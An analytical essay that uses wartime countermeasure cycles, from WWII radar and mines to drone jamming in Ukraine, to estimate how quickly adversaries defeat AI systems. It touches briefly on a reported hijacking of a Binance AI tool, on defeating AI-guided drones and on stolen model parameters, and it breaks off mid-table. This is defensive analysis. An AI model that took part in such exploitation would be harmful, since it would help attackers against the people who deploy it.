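Criminals have more reason than protesters to hide what they are doing, so the known timeline of a theft may reveal little about how long it took to exploit the AI. A November 2026 report by Futurism covers the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's investigation of a theft that October. It describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Those months cover the whole operation, so they are at best an upper limit on the time the thieves spent on the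 AI tool, which could have been an afternoon once they could reach it. "Hijacking" might also mean that they stole an employee's access and gave the tool orders it was right to obey, in which case they hadn't found a weakness in the AI. And if they controlled the tool for weeks before they took the money, the repair time includes weeks when Binance didn't know that anything needed repair.

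## Countermeasure cycles from the Second World War to Iraq

Historians of the Second World War often have records from both sides, unlike Binance's investigators, because the Allies captured German files and questioned German officers. For several devices, they can date when one side first used the device, when the enemy recognized what it was facing, when the enemy first used a countermeasure, and when that countermeasure became widespread. These events and the first side's reply make up a countermeasure cycle.

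None of these devices contained AI, and most of the countermeasures had to be manufactured and installed on ships or aircraft, which takes much longer than sending out new software. The time people took to notice and understand a new device is therefore a better guide to what might happen with AI than the total time they took to counter it.

### Magnetic mines

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a steel ship passing overhead changes the magnetic field, whereas an ordinary sea mine explodes when a ship touches it. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history, reports that sinkings off the east coast made the Navy suspect magnetic mines in the first week of the war, in September 1939. An explosion on 16 September confirmed the suspicion by damaging a ship, the City of Paris, without piercing its hull.

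Britain laid magnetic mines in 1918. In July 1939 it tested a magnetic sweep, a device that sets off mines harmlessly, and it worked reasonably well against British mines. But nobody could design a sweep for German mines without knowing what kind of magnetic change fired them. An improvised sweep exploded a German mine on 20 October, but losses still rose. Mines of all kinds sank 19 ships by the end of October and another 27 merchant ships in November. In mid-November only one of the three deep channels into the Thames was open.

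*Fighting the Secret Weapons* reports that on the night of 22 November, sentries on the Thames Estuary saw a German aircraft drop something into the sea near the beach. The Navy recovered a complete mine the next day, and Lieutenant-Commander Ouvry took it apart at great risk. Engineers could then design a proper sweep, because they knew that the mine reacted to the size of a change in the vertical magnetic field, rather than to how fast the horizontal field changed, as British mines did.

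The Navy also began degaussing ships (reducing their magnetism), usually with electric cables around the hull. The Engineer's *November 1945* says this work built on pre-war research into the magnetism of ships. Even so, treating the whole merchant fleet took about as much effort as arming it.

The losses don't show how well any of this worked. Mines sank 33 merchant ships in December, six more than in November, although the tonnage fell by a third. The figures include ordinary mines, and Germany was running out of magnetic ones. It had started the war with about 1,500 and laid only 470 in the first three months. When Germany saw that Britain could not sweep magnetic mines, it planned a large increase in production, but by then Britain had one to study.

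### Radio beams and misleading success

In 1940 Germany guided bombers at night with a system called Knickebein. A transmitter sent out two slightly overlapping radio beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes. The pilot heard a steady tone where the beams overlapped. If he strayed, he heard dots or dashes and knew which way to turn. A second transmitter aimed another pair of beams across the first, and the crew dropped its bombs where the two overlaps crossed.

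In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), the historian Alfred Price writes that the British first detected the beam signals in June 1940. Churchill ordered a jamming unit, which was ready two months later. The unit first used modified hospital equipment, then a purpose-built transmitter that added extra dashes to the beams.

German crews soon gave up on Knickebein, and the official British account was that jamming had disrupted the beams. Several of the crewmen later told Price that they could usually hear the signals quite easily through the jamming. They worried instead that the British, who evidently knew where the beams were, might send night fighters along them. The RAF had tried this a few times and failed.

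Price found an even more misleading case in X-Gerät, a more accurate beam system that only one German unit used. Britain had a few jammers for it by mid-November 1940, when the unit led an attack on Coventry that killed more than 500 people. The jammers used a tone of 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000, so the German receivers filtered it out. British officers found the error from a captured receiver and had the jammers corrected. No later raid did such concentrated damage, and British intelligence concluded that the correction had worked.

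Many years later, Price asked half a dozen of the unit's radio operators about the jamming, and none remembered hearing it. The officer who had set up the beams said he had switched on decoy beams early, for the British to jam, and the real ones only minutes before the bombers arrived. The unit's raid reports mention effective jamming only four times, all between December 1940 and May 1941. Price blames the destruction of Coventry mainly on a full moon, clear weather, old timbered buildings and weak defences. An AI system's owner who sees less damage after a repair could easily make the same mistake as British intelligence.

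### Radar against submarines

German U-boats ran on batteries underwater and had to surface to recharge them. Those based in France crossed the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, usually surfacing at night. British aircraft could find them by radar but lost contact in the last mile. In June 1942 some aircraft began to carry the Leigh Light, a powerful searchlight for the final approach.

McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* explains why a radar's target can often detect the radar first. The pulse that reaches the submarine weakens with the square of the distance. The echo must also travel back to the aircraft, so it weakens with the fourth power. If the distance doubles, the submarine receives a quarter as much energy and the aircraft a sixteenth.

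The Germans took a British radar from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia in the spring of 1942. They adapted a French receiver, called Metox, to warn U-boats of the radar's pulses. McCue writes that Metox entered service in September, but a table in the same book shows deployment starting in July and finishing in December.

To measure the effect, wartime analysts calculated how much sea the aircraft were in effect searching:

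square miles searched per hour = submarines sighted ÷ (submarines per square mile × hours flown)

Adjusted for changes in the number of U-boats and the amount of flying, McCue's data give a rate of about 213 square miles an hour in September 1942 and 61 in October.

Metox may have been less effective than that drop suggests. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, from a post-war American study by Sternhell and Thorndike, compares aircraft using radar near Trinidad from August 1942 to January 1943 with those not using it. Aircraft using radar made 55 contacts in 12,123 hours, and the others made 35 in 14,608, or about half as many per hour. If Metox had given U-boats reliable warning, radar should have been much less useful. Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that the searchlight had frightened U-boat crews in the Bay into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous,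 and that Metox gave them the confidence to surface at night again.

In February 1943 the Allies began using radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not receive. By May the search rate in the Bay was back to about 210 square miles an hour.

U-boat command did not recognise the cause until September, although the German air force had captured one of the new radars in a bomber at Rotterdam in March and its scientists had soon worked out how it operated. Sternhell and Thorndike call the six-month delay unexplained. *German Search Receivers and Radar*, a history based partly on decoded German messages, describes what U-boat command tried in the meantime. The command first added a visual indicator to Metox in case the pulses were too high-pitched to hear. By chance, some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean were using such pulses, so German engineers seem to have believed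 for a couple of months that they had solved the problem. The Germans then suspected infrared detectors and covered U-boats in special paint, which, according to McCue, made the boats easier to find by radar. In August they banned Metox because it gave off radio waves that aircraft might follow. The British had used false information to encourage the mistakes about infrared and Metox.

In May the Germans had tested a receiver called Naxos, which could in principle pick up the new radar, but it was so insensitive that it detected nothing. They took this as evidence that no such radar was in use.

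An improved Naxos was marginally useful by October, and an effective receiver arrived in April 1944, 14 months after the radar. U-boats gained some safety much sooner by changing their behaviour. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded them, ordered them to stay submerged as much as possible, and the search rate fell from 118 square miles an hour in July 1943 to 24 in August. Staying submerged made their crossings much slower and left them less time to hunt ships.

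The Allies overreacted to Naxos. When they learned of it in December 1943, several squadrons turned off their radar. In the four months from October, aircraft sighted U-boats 46 times at night, compared with the 149 contacts expected from earlier results. Even if Naxos caused the whole shortfall, radar remained far better than searching by eye.

Coastal Command, which flew these patrols for the RAF, had handled an earlier scare better. In 1941 some people suspected that U-boats could already detect its radar, so the command had aircraft off Brest turn their radar off on alternate weeks. The aircraft made 3 contacts in 528 hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on. The numbers are small, but they gave no reason to stop using radar.

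The Germans learned from their slow response. When a bomber with 3-centimetre radar crashed in Berlin in January 1944, they assumed that submarine hunters would soon have it too and started work at once on a receiver to detect it. They began installing the receiver that spring, before the Allies had achieved much with the new radar at sea.

By then the Germans were also fitting the Schnorchel, a breathing tube that let a U-boat run its diesel engines just below the surface. On winter nights near Britain in 1944–45, an aircraft looking for these boats could effectively search a strip of sea about a tenth of a mile wide, about 1% of the width it could search for surfaced U-boats. The Allies adjusted their radars and search patterns but had not solved the problem when the war ended.

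### Foil strips

German radar also directed the guns and searchlights that defended cities. The main type, Würzburg, worked at around 500 megahertz, a wavelength of 60 centimetres. A metal strip half a wavelength long reflects such waves strongly, so Britain made 30-centimetre strips of metallised paper, codenamed Window. About 2,000 of them produced the same echo as a heavy bomber.

British bombers first dropped them over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, with each aircraft releasing one bundle a minute. Jack Furner, a former bomber navigator, recalls in the same issue of the Royal Air Force Historical Society's journal that searchlights waved aimlessly and that intercepted radio traffic showed that German controllers were hopelessly confused. The RAF's *Personal Report No. 7 on Operational Flight* (1943) records 12 aircraft missing out of 751, or 1.6%. Losses had been about 5%. The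 RAF lost 17 and 27 aircraft in two more raids on Hamburg that week.

The Germans responded mostly by changing tactics. Until then a ground controller had used radar to guide each night fighter to a bomber. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* quotes Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, describing how observers now plotted the main stream of bombers and controllers broadcast its position to large numbers of fighters. Over the target, pilots looked for bombers lit from below by fires and searchlights. A German radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin on 23 August said that radar "had nothing to do with our success", as quoted in *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, from the Canadian official history.

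On 31 August Berlin's defenders used parachute flares as well, and 47 of 622 bombers (7.6%) did not return. Bomber Command lost 6.3% on the next raid, on 3 September. Berlin was further away and more heavily defended than Hamburg, so the change of target must explain part of the increase. Still, within about five and a half weeks the Germans could again inflict losses that Bomber Command could not sustain for long.

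### The argument over holding the strips back

Britain could have used the strips much earlier. Trials began in 1941 and the strips were ready by early 1942, according to *Window and the RAF* (2011), a history blog. Furner, a better source, describes a year of argument before Britain decided to use them.

The main objection to using Window, bundles of foil dropped to blind radar, was that Germany would copy it. Anyone who picked up a bundle could see what it was, and German bombers could then have used it against British radar. Fighter Command opposed Window until it had evidence that an improved night-fighter radar could tell foil from aircraft. The Home Secretary and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, also argued against it, and preparations for the invasion of Sicily delayed it further.

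Harris had wanted to use the strips all along. A typical raid sent 750 bombers with about seven men in each, so a 5% loss meant 260 men missing in one night. At that rate, Britain would have lost about 112 aircraft in the first three Hamburg raids, but it used the strips and lost 56. Germany had also sent most of its bombers to the Soviet front in June 1941, so it had much less to gain from copying the strips than Britain had from using them.

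Secrecy protected very little. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans had already considered the same idea and held it back for the same reason.

Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how long the benefit would have lasted. If German fighters had also adapted within six weeks in 1942, using the strips then would have moved the benefit to a time when Bomber Command had fewer aircraft to protect. The delay would then have done little harm, and it gave Fighter Command time to prepare. But if the strips had a lasting benefit, every month of waiting meant more deaths. There is some evidence that the benefit lasted, since bombers kept dropping the strips until the end of the war, and over Berlin the stragglers outside the foil cloud suffered most. Loss rates alone can't settle the question because targets, tactics and aircraft were all changing.

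Holding a device back makes most sense when its advantage will be brief, the enemy is unlikely to invent it independently, and the delay has a definite purpose. Germany might have done better to build up a stock of more than 1,500 magnetic mines before revealing them. Britain might have discovered the mines in the meantime, but otherwise it would have had only the first few weeks of a much larger campaign to respond.

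An AI developer can also keep models in reserve. Zhang and colleagues considered training several models on separate parts of the data, deploying one, and replacing it with another if an adversary steals its parameters. They found that this generally did more harm than good, because each model was trained on less data and was easier to attack.

### The acoustic torpedo

The acoustic torpedo steers towards the noise of a ship's propellers. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, from the same American study as the radar chapter, reports that the Allies knew by early 1943 that Germany had one in production. They already had a suitable decoy in the pairs of parallel steel bars they towed to set off acoustic mines. The bars clattered together in the water and made more noise than a ship. By July an American version for use against torpedoes was in production.

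Germany first used the torpedo against two North Atlantic convoys between 20 and 22 September 1943. It sank at least two escort ships and damaged another. The Admiralty issued advice on countermeasures on 23 September, and by the end of the year escorts could tow noise-makers about 200 yards behind them.

Towing a noise-maker interfered with the ship's own underwater listening, made the ship harder to manoeuvre and warned U-boats early of its approach. It is difficult to calculate whether the protection justified these drawbacks. Of 51 probable hits by acoustic torpedoes during the war, 7 were on ships towing noise-makers, 4 on slow-moving ships and 40 on ships that probably had no countermeasure in use. But the Allies seldom knew about torpedoes that missed, so they could not work out success rates for ships with and without countermeasures.

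German estimates were no better. A German order claimed that the first attack had sunk 12 escorts, when it had sunk three. If the U-boat crews believed this, they had little reason to look for faults in the torpedo.

In June 1944 the Americans captured a U-boat with two of the torpedoes aboard. In 20 test runs that October, the noise-makers gave good protection, partly because their sharp clatter affected the torpedo's steering circuits and made it swerve widely from side to side. Their designers had not intended this, and nobody understood why it happened until after the war.

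### How long the cycles took

| Device | First use | Recognised | First countermeasure | In wide use | Measure of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine | early September 1939 | 16 September 1939 | 20 October 1939 | after November 1939 | 27 merchant ships lost to all mines in November, 33 in December |
| Knickebein | by June 1940 | June 1940 | August 1940 | no clear date | crews stopped relying on the beams |
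| X-Gerät | by autumn 1940 | autumn 1940 | mid-November 1940 | no clear date | effective jamming only four times |
| Metre-wave radar with searchlight | June 1942 | summer 1942 | July to September 1942 | December 1942 | 213 square miles searched per hour in September, 59 in December |
| 10-centimetre radar | February 1943 | September 1943 | October 1943 | April 1944 | 210 square miles per hour in May 1943, 25 in October, largely because U-boats stayed submerged |
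| Foil strips | 24 July 1943 | the same night | by 23 August 1943 | by 31 August 1943 | bomber losses of about 5% before, 1.6% on the first night, 7.6% on 31 August |
| Acoustic torpedo | 20 September 1943 | expected since early 1943 | in production by July 1943 | end of 1943 | 40 of 51 probable hits on ships without a countermeasure |
| Schnorchel | February 1944 | no clear date | none that worked well | none by May 1945 | width of sea searched at night fell to about 1% |

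The first countermeasure usually came one to three months after first use, or after detection in the case of the beams. The noise-maker was in production two months before the torpedo appeared, while 10-centimetre radar had no countermeasure for eight months. Where the date is known, countermeasures took between five and a half weeks and 14 months to come into wide use. The Schnorchel still had no effective countermeasure after 15 months.

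These intervals depend on the starting date chosen. Aircraft had carried metre-wave radar since 1941, and counting from then, Metox took well over a year. The Germans responded quickly only when the searchlight made the radar much more dangerous to them.

McCue averaged the monthly search rate after each side's innovations in the Bay of Biscay, a check that relies less on picking memorable cases. An innovation helped its own side immediately, but the effect began to reverse after about six to eight weeks. The estimate is rough because it comes from a single 25-month campaign in which innovations often overlapped.

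Later wars had similar cycles. In July 1965 a Soviet-built, radar-guided missile shot down an American fighter over North Vietnam. By the end of that year the United States had sent aircraft that could detect and attack the missiles' radar, but most strike aircraft did not carry jammers until the winter of 1966–67. The North Vietnamese needed fewer than 20 missiles for each aircraft they shot down in 1965 and more than 50 in 1967, partly because of jamming and partly because pilots had learned to dodge. Missile crews in turn learned to switch their radar on only briefly.

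From 2003, insurgents in Iraq set off roadside bombs by radio, using parts from car alarms, cordless phones and mobile phones. American forces had some jammers within months but took years to equip most of their vehicles. The insurgents switched to frequencies the jammers did not cover, and also used wires and pressure plates, which jammers cannot stop. They could make these changes without a factory, so they adapted much faster than an army that had to order thousands of jammers. Scott observes in *No time to lose as lessons from Ukraine force the pace* that both sides' technology in Ukraine has changed much faster than in earlier electronic wars.

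### What shortened the intervals

Captured equipment often helped engineers develop countermeasures. British engineers learned in a day by examining the mine from the Thames Estuary what they had not learned from two and a half months of sinkings, and the Germans learned from the radar captured in Tunisia which wavelengths Metox had to cover. But U-boat crews did not benefit from the radar captured at Rotterdam for six months, even though German scientists understood it. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to captured equipment is a leaked copy of the model.

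Preparation helped even when it had another purpose. The noise-maker began as a way to clear mines, and British prewar research on magnetic mines helped with degaussing. In both cases, engineers had all or most of a working design before they knew the details of the enemy's device.

The other side could also detect some devices without capturing them, because radio beams and radar work by sending out radio waves. A magnetic mine sends out nothing, so Britain had to wait until it found one intact to study. A chatbot is more like radar, because it has to send out answers to be useful, and an adversary can learn something from every answer.

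The fastest changes needed no new equipment. Dönitz could send one radio message telling every U-boat to stay submerged, and German night fighter pilots could use the aircraft they already had to look for bombers by the light of fires. An adversary who defeats an AI camera by walking or dressing differently has the same advantage.

Drawing on Second World War electronic warfare, Zhang and colleagues stress that an army needs to be quick to recognise that the enemy has defeated a device, withdraw it and replace it. The Naxos scare is a reason for some caution about withdrawal, because the squadrons that turned off their radar gave up a device that still worked much of the time. They could have learned this from a week's trial like the one off Brest.

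### The cycles that histories leave out

These cases are not a random sample, because historians tend to write more about devices that met a clever countermeasure than about devices the enemy never countered. An average of the recorded intervals therefore makes countermeasures look faster than they were. A smaller bias runs the other way, because a crew that found a simple remedy in a week may never have written it down.

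Most of the cases also come from one war, in which two industrial powers with excellent scientists were desperate to stop attacks on their ships and cities. A few smugglers trying to get past a customs scanner would have far fewer resources, although they would also need to build much less.

The table's most important omission is Allied codebreaking. In February 1942 the Germans strengthened the Enigma cipher machine that U-boats used, which shut the Allies out for most of that year, but Britain could read the messages again for most of 1943. German commanders looked for other explanations of their losses, including infrared detectors and the radio waves from Metox. They never discovered the codebreaking during the war, and the public did not learn of it until the 1970s.

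## Countermeasure cycles in Ukraine since 2022

Nobody can yet compare Russian and Ukrainian records of the war since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Most of the public dates for countermeasures come from Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, who know when a Russian change began to hurt them but often not when Russia first tried it. Even so, the war is a closer guide to AI than the cycles of the 1940s, because both sides can change many of their devices by rewriting software, and some of their drones now use AI to follow a target.

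### How jamming defeats a drone

Most small drones in this war have a human pilot, who sends commands by radio and watches the drone's video on a separate channel. The pilot of an FPV (first-person view) drone watches through goggles and usually flies the drone, with explosives aboard, straight into a vehicle or trench. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* explains that a jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the frequencies the pilot is using. The drone stops receiving commands and crashes, unless its software can bring it home. A jammer can also drown out the video, so the pilot can't see where the drone is going.

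Many drones, shells and bombs also use GPS satellites to find their position. GPS signals are weak, so a jammer on the ground can overpower them. A drone that loses GPS tends to drift off course, and a guided bomb may miss its target. In *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, a senior officer on Ukraine's general staff blames electronic attack for about half of the country's drone losses, which sometimes reached 10,000 a month.

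A drone escapes a jammer if it uses a frequency that the jammer doesn't cover, or if it needs no radio signal at all.

### Small drones and changing frequencies

In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, Ihor Shutyi, who commands the electronic warfare company of a Ukrainian infantry brigade, says his unit met hardly any jamming near Donetsk in late 2022. One of its Mavics, a Chinese consumer drone, survived six months of scouting and dropping munitions. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, where it lost three Mavics within two weeks and jamming brought down a larger drone.

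Jamming clearly shortened the drones' lives, but the two weeks don't measure how fast Russia learned, because the unit had moved and the jammers at Huliaipole may already have been there for months. Shutyi also remembered the Mavic that lasted six months as a veteran, so most of the drones near Donetsk probably didn't last as long.

His own brigade was slow to take up jamming. It received its first jammers around September 2023, but infantry commanders saw no use for them and passed them on to reconnaissance platoons. Most commanders did not want jammers until December, about three months later, when Russian FPV drones hit one position 11 times in a day. They then requested the devices so urgently that they signed the forms without reading them.

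Vehicle-mounted jammers worked well in early 2024, and drivers reported that drones fell in front of their pickups. The standard jammer covered frequencies around 900 megahertz. By spring, Russian drones were using anything from 750 to 1,050 megahertz. A vehicle needed four or five jamming modules by summer and seven by autumn, which was more than a pickup's generator could power.

The most damaging change came in July 2024. According to *Fighting flight* (2025), another article in The Economist, Russian drones in southern Donbas abruptly switched from 700–1,000 megahertz to 400–500. They flew far behind the front, cut off units and destroyed tens of military vehicles a day. Ukraine took weeks to understand the change and obtain jammers that worked at 500 megahertz. That was quick by the standards of the Second World War, but at tens of vehicles a day, Ukraine would have lost hundreds in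 even three weeks.

Changing frequency is often much easier for a drone's owner than for a jammer's. Istek, who leads electronic warfare in another Ukrainian brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda about a drone that hit his unit because its jammers did not cover the right frequency. His team examined the drone's chip and found that it supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 megahertz. Russia could therefore move to any frequency in that range with a software update, while Ukraine would have to buy equipment to jam it. Istek's team now orders some of that equipment in advance, which it can do only because it captured the chip.

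Old frequencies also stay in use. In one part of the front in 2025, about 20% of Russian drones flew at 400–490 megahertz, 30% at the older 720–1,020, and the rest at 2,100–2,300. Ukrainian units had to keep their old jammers when they bought new ones, so each Russian change of frequency added to the equipment they needed.

### Fibre-optic control

A drone can avoid radio by unrolling a glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries the commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on 38 interviews, dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and reports that Ukraine copied the idea a week later.

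That week is little evidence of how fast Ukraine could develop something new, because the fibre-optic drone design had existed for about two years. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Ukraine was waiting for affordable cable, and production grew only in 2024 and 2025.

Russia also needed time to mass-produce fibre-optic drones. Shutyi dates the turning point to the end of 2024, about nine months after the first documented use. That winter, the drones overwhelmed Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region, and he admitted that nothing could counter them.

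Jammers don't work against drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, but soldiers found cruder ways to stop them. The cable catches on branches, so the drones had to fly slowly through the woods around Kursk. One of Molloy's interviewees saw a lot of footage of Ukrainian soldiers shooting them down with shotguns. Another reported a huge demand for hunting shotguns, since hitting a small, fast drone with an assault rifle is nearly impossible.

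Ukraine also built interceptors, drones that destroy other drones in the air. Molloy dates the first downing of a fixed-wing drone by an FPV drone to February 2024, a month before anyone documented the Russian fibre-optic cable, although Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who writes for the Lowy Institute, describes interceptors as a response to fibre-optic control. Ukraine already had the beginnings of a countermeasure when the new threat appeared, as the Allies did with the noise-makers they towed against acoustic torpedoes.

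Russia then adapted to the interceptors. Its crews flew their drones higher, painted them to be harder to spot, and learned to detect interceptors and swerve away. They also studied videos that Ukrainian units posted on social media. Ryan writes that this happened very quickly but gives no dates.

Jammers remained useful after fibre-optic drones appeared. Most drones could still be jammed in early 2025, according to *Fighting flight*, and both sides used fibre-optic and radio-controlled drones together. A fibre-optic drone would find and destroy the jammer, and cheaper radio-controlled drones would follow.

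### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. Ukrainian gunners found it very accurate in 2022. The most detailed public figures on its decline come from a New York Times report by Gall and Golovin (2024), *Russia Counters Some U.S. Weapons in Ukraine*, as summarised in Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. In researchers' data on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, the confirmed hit rate fell from a peak of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August. The cost per hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

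The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments with a similar result. The share of shells that hit their targets fell from more than half in early 2023 to less than 10% some months later. The two newspapers may have drawn on the same study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to the assessments, crews also fired far fewer shells towards the end, and nobody observed where many of them landed. The decline was surely large, but 6% is a rough figure.

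Patt (2024) describes a much faster decline in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, telling a committee of the US Congress that Excalibur's hit rate had fallen from 70% to 6% after six weeks. He took the example from Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence institute. Six weeks is hard to reconcile with a count that shows the decline spread over several months of 2023, after gunners had already used the shell in 2022. The six-week figure may describe the steepest part of the fall, or one section of the front. *Electronic warfare* reports that the failures began in March 2023 and that weeks went by without a successful hit.

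The same article quotes a Western official who claimed in August 2023 that Excalibur was "hitting its targets again". The official gave no numbers, and the study's lowest hit rate was from that month. Washington stopped supplying the shell around November because it failed so often. It is also uncertain what the jammers disrupted. The Ukrainian assessments blame the loss of GPS, while The Economist thought jamming more likely affected the radar fuze, which controls when the shell explodes.

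The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, went through a complete cycle of exploit, repair and re-attack. According to the assessments that The Washington Post obtained:

- Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023, which surprised Russia.
- Their success rate dropped within weeks because they could not resist jamming. Some missed by 65 feet and others by about three-quarters of a mile.
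- In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems.
- Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low point in July.

The first exploit took a few weeks, the repair roughly two months, and the re-attack about two more. The repair was still worthwhile, since more than 60% of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year. Leaked American documents describe part of the repair, a simple change of procedure that required the bomb to acquire a good GPS signal before it left the aircraft.

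Other weapons stayed effective longer. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 small guided bombs that Ukraine dropped hit their targets. Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023, and the last of the assessments dates from April 2024, so the record covers five months at most. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were working at the time to become much less effective within a year.

The effect of a successful countermeasure also depends on the target. Jamming made the rockets fired from HIMARS launchers miss by 50 feet or more. One senior Ukrainian official called HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, although Kyiv still considered the rockets effective. Each view makes sense for some targets. A rocket that lands ten metres off target would miss a pontoon bridge but may still destroy a large ammunition depot.

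### The Starlink fix and what followed

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the best-known example of a rapid repair. In March 2022, Musk said that Russia had jammed some terminals in Ukraine for hours at a time and that a software update had restored them. Dave Tremper, the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, told a conference in April that Starlink had "slung a line of code and fixed it" the next day.

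C4ISRNET's *SpaceX shut down a Russian electromagnetic warfare attack in Ukraine last month* adds that Tremper counted from the day the media reported the jamming. The repair probably took longer than a day when measured from the first jamming, whose date is not public. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX beating Russian jamming attack was 'eyewatering'* also cautions that the story depends on Musk's account being accurate. Tremper's admiration gives that account some support, though he may have known little more about the timing than he read in the news.

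The fix seems to have held for a long time, as The Economist reported in August 2023 that Russia had failed to knock out Starlink. Meanwhile, Russian forces looked for signs that terminals were online and then attacked the terminals themselves, which no update could prevent.

Serious jamming returned in May 2024, about 26 months after the fix. *Russia, in New Push, Increasingly Disrupts Ukraine’s Starlink Service* (Mozur and Satariano, 2024) reports that a Ukrainian brigade's connection slowed drastically just before Russian troops crossed the northern border. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) says this was reportedly the first time Russian jamming had completely knocked out a Ukrainian Starlink connection. It suggests that Russia may have waited to use a new technique, which would mean that Russia developed it in less than 26 months. Musk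 replied that SpaceX was spending "significant resources" against jamming, as The Kyiv Independent's *Musk* reports, but nobody claimed a one-day fix this time.

Later, Ukraine had to stop Russia from using Starlink. The Insider reports that videos of Russian drones using the service to strike 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front had appeared regularly since late 2025. The satellite connection let operators steer the drones in real time, and Ukrainian jammers had little effect on it. By 31 January 2026, Starlink was cutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, a speed that long-range drones exceed and army trucks seldom reach. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister announced that Starlink would disconnect every terminal Ukraine had not registered.

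The repair therefore took at least a month from the first regular videos. It worked quickly. *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander who could now intercept Russian drone pilots' messages because they had gone back to radio. He expected Russia to expand its own alternatives eventually. According to Janes, the minister said in June that the register was still in force.

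The register is a fixed rule, like KataGo's ban on early passing. SpaceX could impose this rule because it runs the network that every terminal has to use, whereas Ukraine does not control which frequencies a Russian drone uses.

### Drones that recognise their targets

The AI on small drones is partly a countermeasure to jamming. *Fighting flight* describes a method it calls last-mile automation, in which a drone flies close to its target and software then locks on to the target's image and steers the rest of the way. Most jammers that protect trenches and vehicles reach only about 50 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away no longer needs the signal they block. A stronger jammer might still cut the link before the drone locks on. Ukrainska Pravda gives a typical range of 200 to 300 metres for jammers that transmit in all directions.

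These systems still automate only part of a drone's operation. *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, November 2025) described AI as being in the "early stages" of helping drone operators on both sides. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (July 2026) notes that every drone still requires at least one human operator, because drones use only elements of machine vision. A member of a Ukrainian brigade told Molloy that manufacturers were working on fully autonomous interceptors "but they are not there yet".

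Some countermeasures target the drone's camera. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian jammer company Kvertus, told The Economist in early 2025 that people were testing flashing lights to dazzle it. The article gives neither results nor a date for the first test. Fog can also obstruct the camera. In November 2025, Russia sent a column of vehicles towards Pokrovsk in dense fog. Drones would normally have destroyed the column.

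Older forms of protection should also work to some extent against AI-guided drones. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes how Russian forces put cages around tanks and used extensive netting. A cage can set off a drone's explosives early, whether a person or software is steering. But Russia adopted these measures against drones with human pilots, so the dates of adoption don't show how quickly it responds to AI.

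Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) mentions a Russian drone that hit a decoy F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield. The drone had a Starlink connection, so a person could have been watching its video and still mistaken the decoy for a real aircraft. A decoy that good would probably fool target-recognition software too. The software may also have weaknesses that no human pilot shares, as did the camera system that failed to detect eight Marines. An army would have to experiment to find them.

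None of these cases includes both the date one side first used onboard target recognition and the date the other side had a repeatable way to defeat it. They therefore can't provide a time to first exploit for AI-guided drones, and the timing of the frequency changes would be a poor substitute. A soldier with a spectrum analyser, which displays the frequencies in use, can see that a drone has moved to 500 megahertz. When an AI-guided drone misses, the soldier may not know whether the camouflage worked, the camera failed or the drone lost its link before it locked on. This could make the software slower to defeat, unless an army captures a working drone and tests it in private.

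### Software, tactics and hardware

Software changed quickly when the people who wrote it could also install it. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% efficiency, while those that relied on companies struggled to reach 20%. He did not define efficiency, and units with good programmers may also have better pilots, so reprogramming probably explains only part of the difference.

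Getting new software approved can take longer than writing it. Patt writes that the American military can take months or even years to approve new software for use. A US defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained that the process was too bureaucratic.

Shutyi's drone crews chose new launch positions according to signal strength, and Ukrainian forces used drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets. Such tactical changes often need no approval and probably happen in days, but the accounts rarely give dates for them.

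The speed of hardware changes depends on supply. Only three companies, in America and Germany, made the spectrum analysers that Ukraine wanted for detecting new frequencies, and delivery took eight months. Manufacturers who control their own production can be much faster. The makers of Ukraine's long-range drones complete major modifications in four to six weeks, according to Molloy, and make smaller changes in between.

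### How long practitioners say a cycle lasts

Officers and analysts often give a single figure for the pace of the war. The figures look comparable but measure different things.

| Who | When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, Royal Air Force | late 2023 | 8 weeks | time between one version of a device and the next |
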